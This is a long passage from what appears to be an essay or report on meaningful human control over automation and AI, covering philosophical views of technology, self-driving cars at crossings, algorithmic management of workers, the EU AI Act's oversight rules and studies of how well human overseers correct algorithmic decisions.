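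The American political theorist Langdon Winner examined these fears in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He described ways in which people lose control of technology without noticing, though he did not think that machines have a will of their own. One is technological drift, in which people adopt a technology for a particular purpose and it has side effects that nobody planned. They gradually come to depend on a whole network of other technologies, because using the first one requires "the entire set of means to the means", as Winner put it (quoted in The Society Pages). Cars, for example, need petrol stations, which need refineries and pipelines.

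Another is reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their goals to suit the technical means they have, as Mars Hill Audio's introduction to an excerpt from the book explains. A school that buys a machine for marking multiple-choice tests may begin to teach mainly what such tests can measure. The university notes *Langdon Winner, Technologies as Forms of Life* summarise a later essay in which Winner compared adopting a technology to signing a contract and learning its terms afterwards. He called this condition somnambulism, or sleepwalking, and distinguished it from determinism.

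Drift is a more serious problem for meaningful human control than strict determinism, because it can happen while everyone controls their own machines. For example, the shops in a small town might replace their tills one by one with card-only machines. Each machine does what its owner wants, and each owner can explain the purchase. Once every shop has switched, a pensioner without a bank card cannot buy bread anywhere in town, although nobody decided that this should happen.

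### Three views of technology and society

In *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society* (2020), the Delft philosopher Ibo van de Poel distinguished three views. According to the first, technology develops by its own laws and determines what happens to society. Jacques Ellul held a version of this view and associated technology with the pursuit of efficiency. Martin Heidegger thought modern technology makes everything, including other people, appear as a resource. Because both saw little room for choice within technology, they looked for an escape outside it, Ellul in religion and Heidegger in poetry.

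Optimists can be determinists too. From the early 1900s, American advertisers presented each new invention as a step in social progress, and people still say that the genie can't be put back in the bottle. Van de Poel finds the same idea in the argument that a country must spend heavily on AI because its competitors will. If every country reasons this way, an AI race does become unavoidable.

The second view is that people make technology and could make it differently. Technologies embody values, and their design determines which ones. In a 1980 essay, Winner, an early supporter of this view, gave the example of American universities that built huge concrete plazas to defuse student demonstrations. But he thought some technologies leave less choice. In his view, the atomic bomb requires an authoritarian organisation to control its risks, whatever its design. Design for values belongs to this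 second view, as do policies that ask researchers to align innovation with society's needs.

On the third view, technology and society evolve together, and neither fully determines the other. Technology is often hard to change, partly for social reasons such as large investments, established organisations and powerful interests. It also creates new things whose effects people cannot fully foresee. Together these features produce a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it but do not know enough about its effects. By the time they know, it is so entrenched that changing it is very difficult. Even the values by which people judge a technology may change as they live with it.

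Van de Poel places meaningful human control under the second view and thinks this view has two blind spots. Controlling AI may be much harder than the view's supporters hope, especially where AI gives countries an economic or military advantage. Supporters may also overlook unintended consequences, including changes to the idea of responsibility. He prefers the third view because it combines insights from the other two and, he believes, describes history better, though he admits this is hard to show.

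His classification fits the emphasis that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven put on early design, when, according to Collingridge, people know least about a technology's effects. But their theory of individual systems assumes less than the second view does. It must reject strict determinism, because requirements for designers are pointless if designers have no choices. Its two conditions for control are still compatible with the third view, and even with a mild determinism about large trends. An engineer who thinks nothing can stop the spread of automated cars can still decide how one of them responds to a cyclist. Requirements that hold throughout a system's life, such as having a person who understands it, suit the third view particularly well.

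Social control over technology also assumes that a society can change the large trends. On the second view it generally can, while on the third this depends on when it tries, what it has already built and how much it is willing to pay.

### The European statement of 2018

The *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018), by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, turned meaningful human control from a principle for weapons into a general one. The group advises the president of the European Commission. Jeroen van den Hoven, one of its members, was the statement's sole rapporteur, according to TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He and Santoni de Sio published the theory of tracking and tracing in the same year.

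The group saw a broad consensus in the debates on weapons and automated vehicles that meaningful human control is essential for moral responsibility. It took this to mean that people, not software, should have the final say and the moral responsibility that comes with it. It also argued from human dignity that people should be able to decide which values technology serves, because only human beings are autonomous in the original sense of setting their own norms. The group inferred that people must be able to intervene meaningfully in matters that concern them, and that managing them as if they were objects or data is wrong even where it is technically possible.

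The group criticised the public debate about self-driving cars for concentrating on unavoidable crashes in which a car must "choose" whom to kill. It wanted people to ask instead which earlier design decisions had led to that situation, and who should weigh the conflicting values in such designs. A driver cannot make those decisions in the seconds before a crash, which is a good reason to extend control beyond the driver.

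Several of the statement's nine principles concern control. Under "autonomy", people must be able to choose whether, when and how to delegate decisions to a system, and users must be able to stop it if they think this is morally necessary. Under "responsibility", developers should build and use these systems only in ways that serve the global social and environmental good, as determined by democratic deliberation. Under "democracy", key decisions about regulating AI should come from public debate.

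These principles put different people in control. A user may want a function that the public has prohibited, or refuse one that the public has made compulsory. The group did not explain how user control and public control fit together, and called for a wide public discussion of the values at stake. Its claim of consensus was also optimistic, because the governments negotiating on weapons agreed so little about the phrase. The statement still had some influence. According to a March 2018 announcement carried by WiredGov, the EU's guidelines on AI ethics would build on it.

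### Two ideals in one concept

Abbink and colleagues made the double purpose explicit in their introduction to a 2024 research handbook on meaningful human control. They write that the concept captures the moral ideal of maintaining individual control and responsibility within complex technical systems, and the political ideal of keeping some form of social control over technological development and so pushing back technological determinism.

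Some of the handbook's chapters are about individuals, such as surgeons and soldiers, while others are about states, regulators and whole traffic systems. A chapter by Frank Flemisch and colleagues develops a model that begins with one person and one AI system and expands to organisations, societies and the global environment. Such a model can show how the levels affect one another, but not that control at one level produces control at the next, as the example of the town with card-only tills illustrates.

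The introduction supports combining the two ideals mainly with history. It describes how concern about the power of technology led to design for values and frameworks for responsible innovation, and presents meaningful human control as continuing this work. It also warns against overrating control, because a self-driving car, for instance, cannot be drunk. Ezio Di Nucci, one of the handbook's authors, argues in *Too Much Control* (2022) that excessive control can hinder de-escalation in war and shift blame and guilt onto patients in health care. If a device lets diabetics adjust their insulin at any moment, for example, their doctor may treat every bad reading as their fault.

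In *Human Freedom in the Age of AI*, Santoni de Sio (2024) connects the two ideals through freedom, which he thinks AI threatens in three ways. It gives employers new ways to control and exploit workers. It may make people less able to control their own decisions and take responsibility for them. It also gives governments and technology companies power to steer political debate, which makes it harder for citizens to take part freely. He argues that people can still protect and even increase their freedom by designing AI for that purpose.

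The order of Santoni de Sio's book suggests how he relates individual control to politics. Chapters on responsibility gaps and the theory of meaningful human control lead to one on its social dimensions, then to a part on design for democracy, with chapters on deliberation, experimentation and "anti-power". Interviewed by Lafuente Alcazar and Dokkum in *Book launch* (2024), he said that he and his colleagues had seen the concept as a practice for designers as well as an idea for regulators, and believed it could apply in many domains besides weapons. He recommended participatory design, which gives the people affected by a system a part in making it, as a complement to value-sensitive design. He also said that anyone who wants to design for democracy must first know what direction democracy should take.

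The two ideals have freedom in common. A clerk who approves whatever the software recommends has lost some control over her own decisions. If she and her fellow citizens also have no say in whether public offices use such software, they have lost some control over their common life. But restoring one kind of control does not restore the other. The office could give the clerk more time and better information for each decision without consulting the public.

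### The argument for social control

The case for applying the theory to societies can be put together from these writings and the earlier work on cars and responsibility gaps:

1. Control over a system does not require less automation, because a more automated system may respond better to human reasons.
2. Groups and institutions can be controllers, because a system can respond to reasons that a legislature or a road authority has expressed in rules.
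3. People can design institutions as well as devices, including the training, licensing and inspection through which someone comes to understand a system and answer for it.
4. Responsibility connects technical choices with public reasons. If a choice affects the public, the person who answers for it has to defend it with reasons that citizens can examine and dispute.
5. A society can therefore control its automation to the extent that its institutions decide which reasons systems should follow, make the systems follow them and hold people responsible for the results.

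The first premise implies that social control need not be hostile to machines. A country could automate most of its railways and gain more control over them if the new system responded better to the needs of passengers and the public. The fourth premise contributes most to the political ideal. An engineer can justify a design to her employer by saying it is cheaper, but a family living next to the factory is entitled to a reason that also takes account of their interests.

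The conclusion does not follow for technology as a whole, because the premises concern particular systems and decisions. In the town with the card-only tills, no one is responsible for the combined effect of all the purchases. Society would gain control if the council had to review such changes regularly and could require shops to accept cash. Social control therefore needs good control over each machine and also institutions that review the combined effect and have the power to act on it.

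A society also has to form its own reasons. Abbink and colleagues quote Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". It is clear who "we" are when a machine has a single owner, but a city where some residents want faster deliveries and others want quiet streets has no shared purpose until a fair procedure produces a decision. The losing side then needs a chance to reopen that decision.

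A deeper difficulty is that guidance control, on which Fischer and Ravizza base responsibility, does not include the power to do otherwise. A country's parliament might vote to automate the ports after examining the plan carefully, and it would normally have rejected a bad plan. Unknown to its members, competition from neighbouring ports would have forced automation on them whatever they decided. By Fischer and Ravizza's standard, parliament may well be responsible for the decision. Yet the country could not have taken another course, and the ability to do so is what determinists deny and the political ideal promises.

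A society therefore needs some regulative control as well as guidance control, but not complete freedom of choice. The country with the ports might be unable to prevent automation but able to decide how quickly to introduce it, who owns the new cranes and what happens to the dockworkers. Its control over the change depends on how many of these choices it can actually make.

A society also cannot be declared in control of its technology just because someone ought to answer for it. Abbink and colleagues make this point about the law, which cannot call a person a controller just to make that person accountable, but has to establish control by some independent criterion. For a society, the tracking condition suggests asking whether the technology would change if the public changed its mind for good reasons, and how long that would take. Historians could answer this for past decisions. A parliament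 that has ordered an industry to change its machines, and seen them change, has better evidence of control than one that has only published principles.

### Other ways to frame the question

Meaningful human control is one of several competing ideas about how a society should deal with automation. Suppose a company heats a whole city through underground pipes, and its software decides which buildings get less heat during very cold weather.

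The simplest demand is to keep a human in the loop. Nathan Wood, who writes about military AI, reports the view that an autonomous system is not under meaningful human control unless people take part in its decisions or at least oversee them. The heating company could meet this demand by having an employee approve every reduction, which inspectors could easily check. But if the software proposed 3,000 reductions in an hour, the employee would have 1.2 seconds for each. A human in the loop can also help run a system without having any influence on what it is for. The employee would have no say in whether hospitals come before offices, because the company settled that when it bought the software.

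The European Union adopted the idea of trustworthy AI. Its expert group's 2019 guidelines require AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, as Digital Watch's *EU High-Level Expert Group presents ethics guidelines for AI* reports. They add seven more detailed requirements, starting with human agency and oversight. The heating company would have to test its software, document it and check whether it treated some districts unfairly. Trustworthy AI is a better standard than meaningful human control in one respect. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has control of it, but nobody would call that weapon trustworthy.

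Trustworthiness, however, is mainly a quality of the system, while control is a relation between the system and particular people. The heating software could be lawful, fair and reliable even if residents could not change its priorities. They could trust it as passengers trust a good ferry, which is enough for many purposes. But if the city's needs changed, they would also want to be able to change the software's priorities.

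A third approach comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, whose best-known modern defender is Philip Pettit. On this view, people are unfree when someone else has arbitrary power over them, even if that person never uses it, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Such power is called domination, and it may exist even when a system works well. If the heating company could cut off any household without having to justify itself, the residents would depend on its goodwill even in a winter when everyone stayed warm.

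The republican approach shows a weakness in both conditions for meaningful human control. The software might respond perfectly to the residents' needs, and a well-informed manager might answer for it, only because the company's current owners are decent people. New owners could change this. Freedom from domination would require rights that do not depend on the owners, such as the right to appeal to an independent body or to vote on the order in which buildings lose heat.

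But the republican approach offers engineers less. A right of appeal does not help the software recognise a flat with a newborn baby, and an appeal body can do little if nobody understands why the software cut the heat. Santoni de Sio uses both ideas, with chapters on control and one on domination at work. This seems right, because the two original conditions describe a system that people can direct, while the idea of domination helps to decide who must share in directing it. A state could control all its automation, which would satisfy the determinist's critics, but still leave its citizens unfree by ignoring them.

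### Values for systems that keep changing

All these approaches have trouble with a system that changes after people have approved it. Van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, gives three reasons why technology has unintended effects. Its makers may have been careless, they may have lacked knowledge that they could not reasonably have had, or the outcome may still have been open because it depended on later events and choices. Design for values mostly reduces carelessness and does less about the other two causes, which matter more for systems that learn from their surroundings.

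Such a system can lose a value that its designers gave it, which van de Poel calls disembodying the value. The heating software might at first protect elderly residents. If it then learned to keep complaints low, and elderly people complained less, it could start reducing their heat first.

Supporters of machine ethics want to prevent this by giving AI a moral sense of its own. Van de Poel objects that nobody understands human moral abilities well enough to reproduce them, and that more complex systems tend to produce more surprises. He proposes instead that people keep control over how a system evolves by means of what he calls meta-values. These set limits on how the system may change, whereas ordinary values apply to what it does at a given time. His main examples are:

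- **Reversibility:** people can return the system to an earlier state, for instance because it has stored previous versions of itself.
- **Adaptability:** people can adjust the system when it develops in a bad direction.
- **Transparency:** people can find out how and why it changed.
- **Accountability:** someone has to account for the way it has evolved.

Designers would build these in as fixed constraints, so that the system could not lose them as it learned. Van de Poel leaves fairness and the avoidance of harm off the list, because what counts as fair or harmful depends more on context and may change over time. He thinks designers should deal with those values in each system separately. He also recommends treating the introduction of AI as a social experiment, with rules and institutions for conducting it responsibly.

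Part of Van de Poel's reasoning is democratic. He thinks most systems should leave some room for people to intervene or to use them in unplanned ways, because users and later generations may rank values differently from the designers. Engineers often try to limit what people can do with a machine. A chainsaw, for example, runs only if the user presses two controls, which keeps both hands away from the chain. Van de Poel accepts this limit for chainsaws. He acknowledges that leaving room for unplanned uses also allows misuse, and would decide case by case how much to leave.

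Meta-values are a useful addition to the theory because they keep other options open, which is necessary for social control but not for individual responsibility. They also partly answer Collingridge's dilemma, since a city that cannot foresee the effects of its heating software can still insist on being able to undo them.

Reversing the software does not reverse everything that has happened around it, though. Van de Poel wants only the system's own evolution to be reversible, since no one could reverse all of its consequences. After ten years, the engineers who knew how to ration heat by hand may have retired, and the company may have removed the manual valves. The city could then go back to the old program, but it could no longer manage without one. To keep manual control possible, it would have to pay for people and equipment that it rarely used.

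If only the company can restore an earlier version of the software, residents depend on the company as much as before. Reversibility would give the city control only if a public body had the authority to order a reversal and knew the software well enough to recognise when it should.

### Too many meanings?

In 2023, the philosopher Scott Robbins argued that people use "meaningful human control" as if its meaning were obvious, although each of its three words can be understood in several ways. "Meaningful" may describe the human, who must be competent to control the system, as a radiologist is with software that reads X-rays. It may describe the control, which is not meaningful if, for example, a driver has too little time to react. It may also refer to what people control, such as their judgements of what is good or beautiful.

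"Human" could mean the designer, the operator, the government or a person subject to the system. Robbins illustrates the last with his experience as a cyclist. He looks drivers in the eye to make sure they have seen him, and changes his course if they haven't. He can't do this with an automated car, so he loses some control over his safety even if everyone in the car or at the company has plenty of control. "Control" may concern the data used to train a system, its inputs and outputs, the settings in which people may use it, or what counts as a good human life.

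Robbins objected that designers and companies tend to pick a single meaning of "meaningful human control" and neglect the rest. He did not want to abandon the phrase or find its one true meaning. He counted Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory among the narrow interpretations because he read its tracking condition as requiring machines to control themselves in a human-like way, possibly with no human involved in a particular decision.

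This reading of the theory is mistaken because the condition does not require a system to reason like a human. A barrier that keeps cyclists out of the path of automated cars can help satisfy it without reasoning. Robbins's description also leaves out the tracing condition. He is right that no human needs to take part in each decision, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this deliberately.

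The wider objection can also be met, because most of the meanings on Robbins's list concern different questions: who has control, what they control, and whether their control is good enough. These meanings are compatible, just as a driver can control the steering while a council controls the road layout. The phrase "meaningful human control" becomes reasonably precise once a speaker says who is supposed to control what, and by which standard. A designer could use Robbins's list to check whether anyone, such as the cyclist, has been forgotten.

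The objection remains strong where people use the same phrase for individual responsibility and for a society's power over technology. Social control has a different controller, and it also needs open alternatives and a fair way of reaching decisions. A carmaker might prove that its engineers understand every car it sells, and a minister might cite this as proof that the country controls the automation of its roads. A separate term, such as "social control over technology", makes it easier to see that the minister has moved from one kind of control to the other.

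## Traffic, work and public decisions under social control (2021 to 2026)

Judging a minister's claim that her country controls its automation requires examining particular systems to find out whose reasons their behavior reflects. City streets, workplaces and welfare offices are good places to look because many of the people affected by automation there neither chose it nor operate it.

### Cars, cyclists and pedestrians

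Road users are less predictable in a city than on a motorway. People cross between parked cars, cyclists change course, and everyone relies on small cues to judge who will give way. Automated cars are bad at interpreting these cues, and people find it hard to tell what the cars will do. Some pedestrians may also step out in front of automated cars anywhere once they learn that the cars always stop.

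The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids had described three ways to coordinate automated cars with human drivers. In *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023), Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio extended them to pedestrians and cyclists and argued that all three have moral drawbacks.

- **Make automated cars drive like people.** The cars would speed where most drivers speed, and might edge forward to discourage someone from loitering in the road. Their designers would then be deciding which traffic laws to break, although those laws came from a democratic process. A driver who crosses a solid line to avoid a collision may have to convince a judge that it was necessary and proportionate. A car that has merely picked up a common habit has no such justification.
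- **Make people behave like automated cars.** Drivers would get speed limiters and alcohol locks, and pedestrians might wear devices that buzz when they are about to do something risky. This costs freedom and privacy. It is also unfair to pedestrians, who had no say in whether automated cars came onto their street.
- **Hand difficult situations back to the driver.** Handovers are dangerous, and manufacturers can blame drivers for failing at a task that hardly anyone could do. Drivers also lose the free time that automation promised them.

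Mecacci and colleagues argue that these drawbacks arise because control is missing or held by the wrong party. In the first case, manufacturers take over decisions from the legislature. In the second, the state or the designers take over decisions from people on the street. In the third, drivers regain control of the car but may not be able to drive it well. Mecacci and colleagues therefore ask who should control which part of the traffic system, and when, rather than whether cars should adapt to people or people to cars. They would hand driving back to a person only if no other arrangement met the tracking and tracing conditions better.

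This works well for the first two strategies. It is less convincing for a commuter who can no longer read on the way to work, because the commuter loses an hour of leisure rather than moral control.

### Whose reasons a crossing follows

Their worked example is a zebra crossing. They rank the people involved by how directly they affect the crossing and are affected by it:

1. pedestrians and cyclists;
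2. drivers and passengers;
3. the designers of the vehicles;
4. the road authority, together with the government and society's general values.

The system should follow the lowest level whose reasons are compatible with those of every level above it. A higher level doesn't count if it conflicts with the levels above it.

When a pedestrian steps onto the crossing lawfully, her reasons are compatible with the law and with the car's design, so the car stops. If the driver wants to keep going, his wish conflicts with the law and cannot block hers, so the car refuses his command. If a pedestrian instead stands on the crossing just to hold up traffic, he is in conflict with the law, and the system lets the people in the car choose how to respond. They may honk, steer carefully around him or leave the matter to the car's default behaviour, but they may not run him over, because protecting his life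 is still one of society's reasons.

The provision about higher levels in conflict fixes a flaw in Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's earlier algorithm, in which a plan that the law had blocked could still block other reasons. Under the old rules, the driver's unlawful plan might have stopped the car from giving way. But the new rule still lets the top level override all the others, so the lower levels could not block an unjust law.

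Mecacci and colleagues admit that pedestrians and drivers are about equally close to what happens at the crossing. They put pedestrians first on moral grounds, because pedestrians are more vulnerable and lose more when they lack control. That is a good reason, but a city council might reasonably want to vote on whether pedestrians should come first.

In the example, the car must be able to tell a slow pedestrian from an obstructive one. Mecacci and colleagues say this needs further research, and suggest that physical barriers and a well-arranged street could achieve much of the same result without more advanced AI. For instance, a raised crossing that forces every vehicle to slow down protects pedestrians whatever their motives.

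### When road users disagree

The fourth level treats society as if it had a single set of reasons, but parents outside a school may want cars to drive slowly while bus passengers on the same street want to get to work on time.

Mecacci and colleagues consider a version of this objection. A pedestrian always has an interest in slower cars, so a system that puts pedestrians first would seem to leave drivers no freedom. They answer that pedestrians care about things besides safety, and that a sufficiently responsive system could find a compromise, such as tolerating some speeding where it endangers few people. They add that their theory does not determine which values should take priority.

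Speeding is a poor example, because nobody is speeding if the council has raised the limit. If the old limit still applies, the designers are again choosing which law to break, which was the objection to cars that imitate people.

They could give a better reply, that a fair procedure can supply the decision the system has to track, as in the city divided over fast deliveries and quiet streets. Suppose a council votes nine to eight to set the limit outside the school at 20 kilometres per hour. The theory adds a test of whether the vote matters, which is whether the cars would drive differently if one councillor had voted the other way. This reply makes the theory depend on politics for its content. It also explains why it would be wrong for a manufacturer to work out its own compromise between parents and bus passengers, even a sensible one.

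### Too much control for a pedestrian

Tracing causes a different problem at the crossing. Mecacci and colleagues write that designers must make sure the system never responds to the reasons of people who lack the knowledge and awareness that tracing requires. Taken literally, this would mean a car should not respond to a six-year-old who wants to cross, because she does not understand the car and cannot be responsible for it.

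They can hardly intend this. The solution is to distinguish protecting someone from letting that person direct the system. The car stops for the child because legislators and designers, who can answer for the decision, have decided that it must. The child benefits from their control but has none herself. The same is true of most adults on the crossing, so it is misleading to call every pedestrian the car protects one of its controllers.

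The description could also do harm. Mecacci and colleagues propose teaching pedestrians and cyclists how to deal with automated traffic, and call this "an expected price to pay" for spreading control and responsibility more evenly. Di Nucci warns that patients who get more control over their treatment may also end up with the blame, and pedestrians and cyclists face the same risk. After a collision, a manufacturer could point out that the cyclist had taken the course and should have known that the car has trouble with bicycles at dusk.

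The defenders' best answer is that this would not be meaningful control. Mecacci and colleagues hold that pedestrians or drivers are less to blame for failing to meet an obligation if they had no fair chance to meet it. The rule that responsibility must not exceed authority, nor authority exceed ability, leads to the same conclusion. A course gives the cyclist some knowledge but no authority over how the car behaves, so most of the responsibility stays with those who have that authority. On this view, Di Nucci is objecting to giving people tasks and calling them control. That answers the objection of principle, but a city that adopts the theory still has to make sure its courts and insurers distinguish such tasks from control.

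### Software that manages workers

Software lets employers direct workers more closely and with fewer managers. In algorithmic management, a program assigns tasks, sets times, monitors performance and sometimes decides who gets the next shift. Because instructions arrive on a phone, the worker may have nobody to negotiate with.

In *The future of work*, Santoni de Sio, Almeida and van den Hoven (2021) treat AI at work as a question of freedom and justice, with platform companies as one example. They think compensating people who lose out with a basic income is not an adequate response, and that society should also judge, through an inclusive and deliberative process, how companies develop the technology. They argue that justice depends on more than how much each person receives. They draw on Michael Walzer's idea that different social practices have their own goals and values, and on Amartya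 Sen's idea that what matters is what people are actually able to do and be. They also count mental capacities as a form of capital, because AI is used to make money from what people know and pay attention to.

A courier on a basic income could afford to resign, which would give her some protection from a bad employer, but the remaining couriers would still work under the same software. And if good nursing requires time to talk to patients, a scheduling program that removes this time damages the work even if it raises wages. Though not theirs, these examples show why the argument leads from compensation to software design. Santoni de Sio developed this connection further in the chapter on domination at work in *Human freedom in the age of AI*.

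Managers at a hypothetical delivery company want more deliveries per shift. Their software cuts the time allowed for each delivery from 12 minutes to 10, so a courier makes 36 deliveries in six hours instead of 30. The software does exactly what the managers want, and would allow 11 minutes if they wanted that. An operations director understands it thoroughly and accepts that she must answer for its effects, but the couriers ride through red lights to keep up.

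This software is under meaningful human control if tracking means responding to the reasons the people in charge act on, much like the weapon of a commander who orders an unlawful attack. If tracking means responding to good reasons, the software fails the test, because danger to couriers and pedestrians makes no difference to the times it sets. The second interpretation is closer to what society needs, but the first is still useful because it gives a court grounds to reject the director's attempt to blame the algorithm.

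Suppose the director then reconsiders and sets the software to allow enough time for safe riding. The system now meets both conditions, even on the more demanding reading. But like the residents whose heating depended on decent owners, the couriers have no control over it.

### Domination by the people in control

Republican theorists would call the couriers' position domination. In *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Maas (2025) applies this idea to AI in sectors such as healthcare and public administration. She distinguishes the "shapers" who develop and deploy a system from the people it affects. The shapers dominate the others for three reasons: they make the important decisions, the technology is opaque, which makes it hard to hold them to account, and wider social and economic structures strengthen their position and make it harder for others to challenge them.

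Maas holds that people are free only if they control any interference in their lives. This is almost the opposite of how most writing on automation uses the word "control". Engineers and soldiers ask whether a person controls the machine, whereas republican theorists ask whether the people affected control that person. The delivery company controls its machine, but the people affected do not control the company.

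Maas therefore thinks it is not enough to make a system more explainable or to invite the people affected to take part on a voluntary basis. A company can listen to its couriers at a workshop and still do what it had planned. She proposes "design for non-domination", which would take account of law, politics and the economy as well as the device.

Capasso (2022), in *Positions of Power*, uses republican theory to criticise existing approaches to meaningful human control and to distinguish their political consequences more finely. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), she holds that an employer's authority becomes a problem when it turns into domination, with one side structurally subordinate to the other. The economist Albert Hirschman described how people can respond to an organisation that treats them badly by leaving (exit) or complaining (voice). Capasso argues that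 neither is sufficient against management by AI, which can reinforce discriminatory norms and weaken workers' collective bargaining.

For example, a courier gains little by leaving if every delivery company in town buys the same software. Nor does it help much to complain if she sees only her own times and cannot show that the program treats a whole group worse.

Supporters of meaningful human control have good reason to accept this objection, and they largely do. Van den Hoven supervised Maas's dissertation, and Mecacci and colleagues borrow from Pettit when they object to manufacturers deciding which traffic laws to break, writing that such decisions may fail to "track the interests and ideas of ordinary people". But Pettit's theory requires that power be *forced* to track people's interests, whereas the director who tracked her couriers' interests by giving them more time did so voluntarily.

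The best reply is therefore to make that force part of the system being examined. If a works council can veto a change in delivery times, the software's behaviour depends on the couriers' reasons, whoever the director is. The European Union's 2024 directive on platform work, which member states must write into national law by 2 December 2026, moves in this direction. Platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years with workers' representatives involved, and a human being must take any decision to close a worker's account. But involvement is weaker than a veto, and republicans can fairly say that their theory, not the tracking condition, explains why the difference matters.

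### Article 14 of the AI Act

Europe's main legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It applies to high-risk systems, including many used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Paragraph 1, reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 14*, an unofficial copy of the text, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), decide against using the system, reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

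| | Tracking and tracing | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Who exercises control | Anyone whose reasons the system follows, including legislators and designers | The people who oversee the system |
| When | From design onwards | While the system is in use |
| What the system must do | Respond to the relevant human reasons | Allow people to understand, override and stop it |
| What a person must know | What the system can do, and that others may blame them for its effects | How to interpret the output, and the risk of relying on it too much |

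Article 14 explicitly includes the power to override or stop the system, while the original tracing condition left the power to intervene mostly implicit. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A company could not meet this requirement by appointing someone who is forbidden to override anything.

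But Article 14 has no equivalent of tracking. A benefits office could let staff override a program whose only purpose was to find reasons to refuse people, and the article would not rule out that purpose. Other parts of the Act deal with risks, data quality and discrimination, so this is a limit of the article rather than of the whole Act. Article 14 also doesn't settle who will answer for a bad decision. An overseer might know how to interpret a score and still assume that the supplier is responsible.

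The Act's original timetable would have applied these duties from August 2026. Shortly before that, the EU amended it with Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. The new dates, as given in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, are:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or access to essential services;
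- **2 August 2028** for high-risk systems built into products that EU safety law already covers.

Public authorities also benefit from a transitional rule, listed separately in FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The original Act gave them until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply. For some years, citizens may therefore encounter older systems that do not yet have to allow the effective oversight required of new ones.

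### What human overseers manage to do

A right to override a computer is useful only if people can tell when to use it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithmic decisions effectively. His evidence suggests that people often cannot.

He based this conclusion partly on a 2019 study of his own, in which he and the computer scientist Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to predict whether defendants would reoffend or fail to appear in court, with or without a computer's risk score. People who saw the score still made worse predictions than the computer did alone. They could not tell how accurate they or the computer had been. They also used the scores unevenly, which raised their predictions of risk for black defendants and lowered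 them for white ones. The economist Alex Albright found a similar pattern among actual judges in Kentucky, who were more likely to depart from a lenient recommendation when the defendant was black.

These findings suggest that overseers may follow a bad recommendation, and that when they depart from one, they may make the outcome less fair. The findings also support Di Nucci's general point, since giving an office's staff more discretion may simply let their prejudices affect more decisions.

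Green argues that human oversight makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and, when the algorithm causes harm, lets the agency and the vendor blame the employee who approved its output. He proposes making institutional oversight the main safeguard instead, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes would work. The public would then have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the algorithm.

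Later experiments had more varied results. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three studies in the Netherlands. In the first, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert. The second, with 904 participants, had the same result, but people followed advice more readily when it fitted stereotypes about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, showed no sign of either special deference to the algorithm or the stereotyping effect. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, although they could not compare these officials with officials who had never heard of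 the scandal.

In 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a larger experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some received advice from an AI that discriminated, and others from one that its developers had made fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants indicated that they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness and that they wanted guidance on when to override the advice.

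The studies disagree about whether people trust machines too much, but in all of them a person who sees one case at a time can hardly detect a pattern across thousands. A loan officer who looks at a single rejected woman cannot know that the program rejects women more often than equally qualified men, while someone with access to all the decisions can find out quickly. This favours Green's institutional approach and fits the tracing condition, which does not require the responsible person to review each case.

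Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems, and to notify an authority of the result. It does not require the public's approval, which Green's proposal would. That proposal depends on citizens and their representatives examining an algorithm more carefully than an overworked official does. They will at least have more time, and they can refuse the whole system, not just one of its outputs.

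### How systems change their overseers

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist in London, thinks the difficulty goes deeper than people lacking the time or information to exercise control. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, she rejects the assumption that technologies are neutral tools for users with fixed purposes, because tools also shape what people want to do and what seems reasonable to them. She illustrated this with the telephone in an earlier essay for the ICRC's blog, *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*. People bought smartphones to communicate, and the phones then changed what they expect of one another and what they pay attention to.

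She describes three limits on a person who works with military AI, and each has a civilian counterpart.

- **Cognitive.** People can reason deliberately or automatically. With fast computer systems they tend to do the second, which ignores doubt and missing evidence.
- **Epistemic.** An AI system can work only with what someone has turned into data. Friendship, enmity and other changing relations are hard to label, so they drop out of the picture that the operator sees.
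- **Temporal.** Militaries want these systems because they are fast, and speed leaves less time to think.

Schwarz discusses an American targeting system that gives a vehicle's crew a list of "objects of interest". The crew makes the final choice, but only from that list. A welfare office worker who goes through a list of suspicious applications every day is in a similar position. After a year, she may find it natural to think of applicants as risks.

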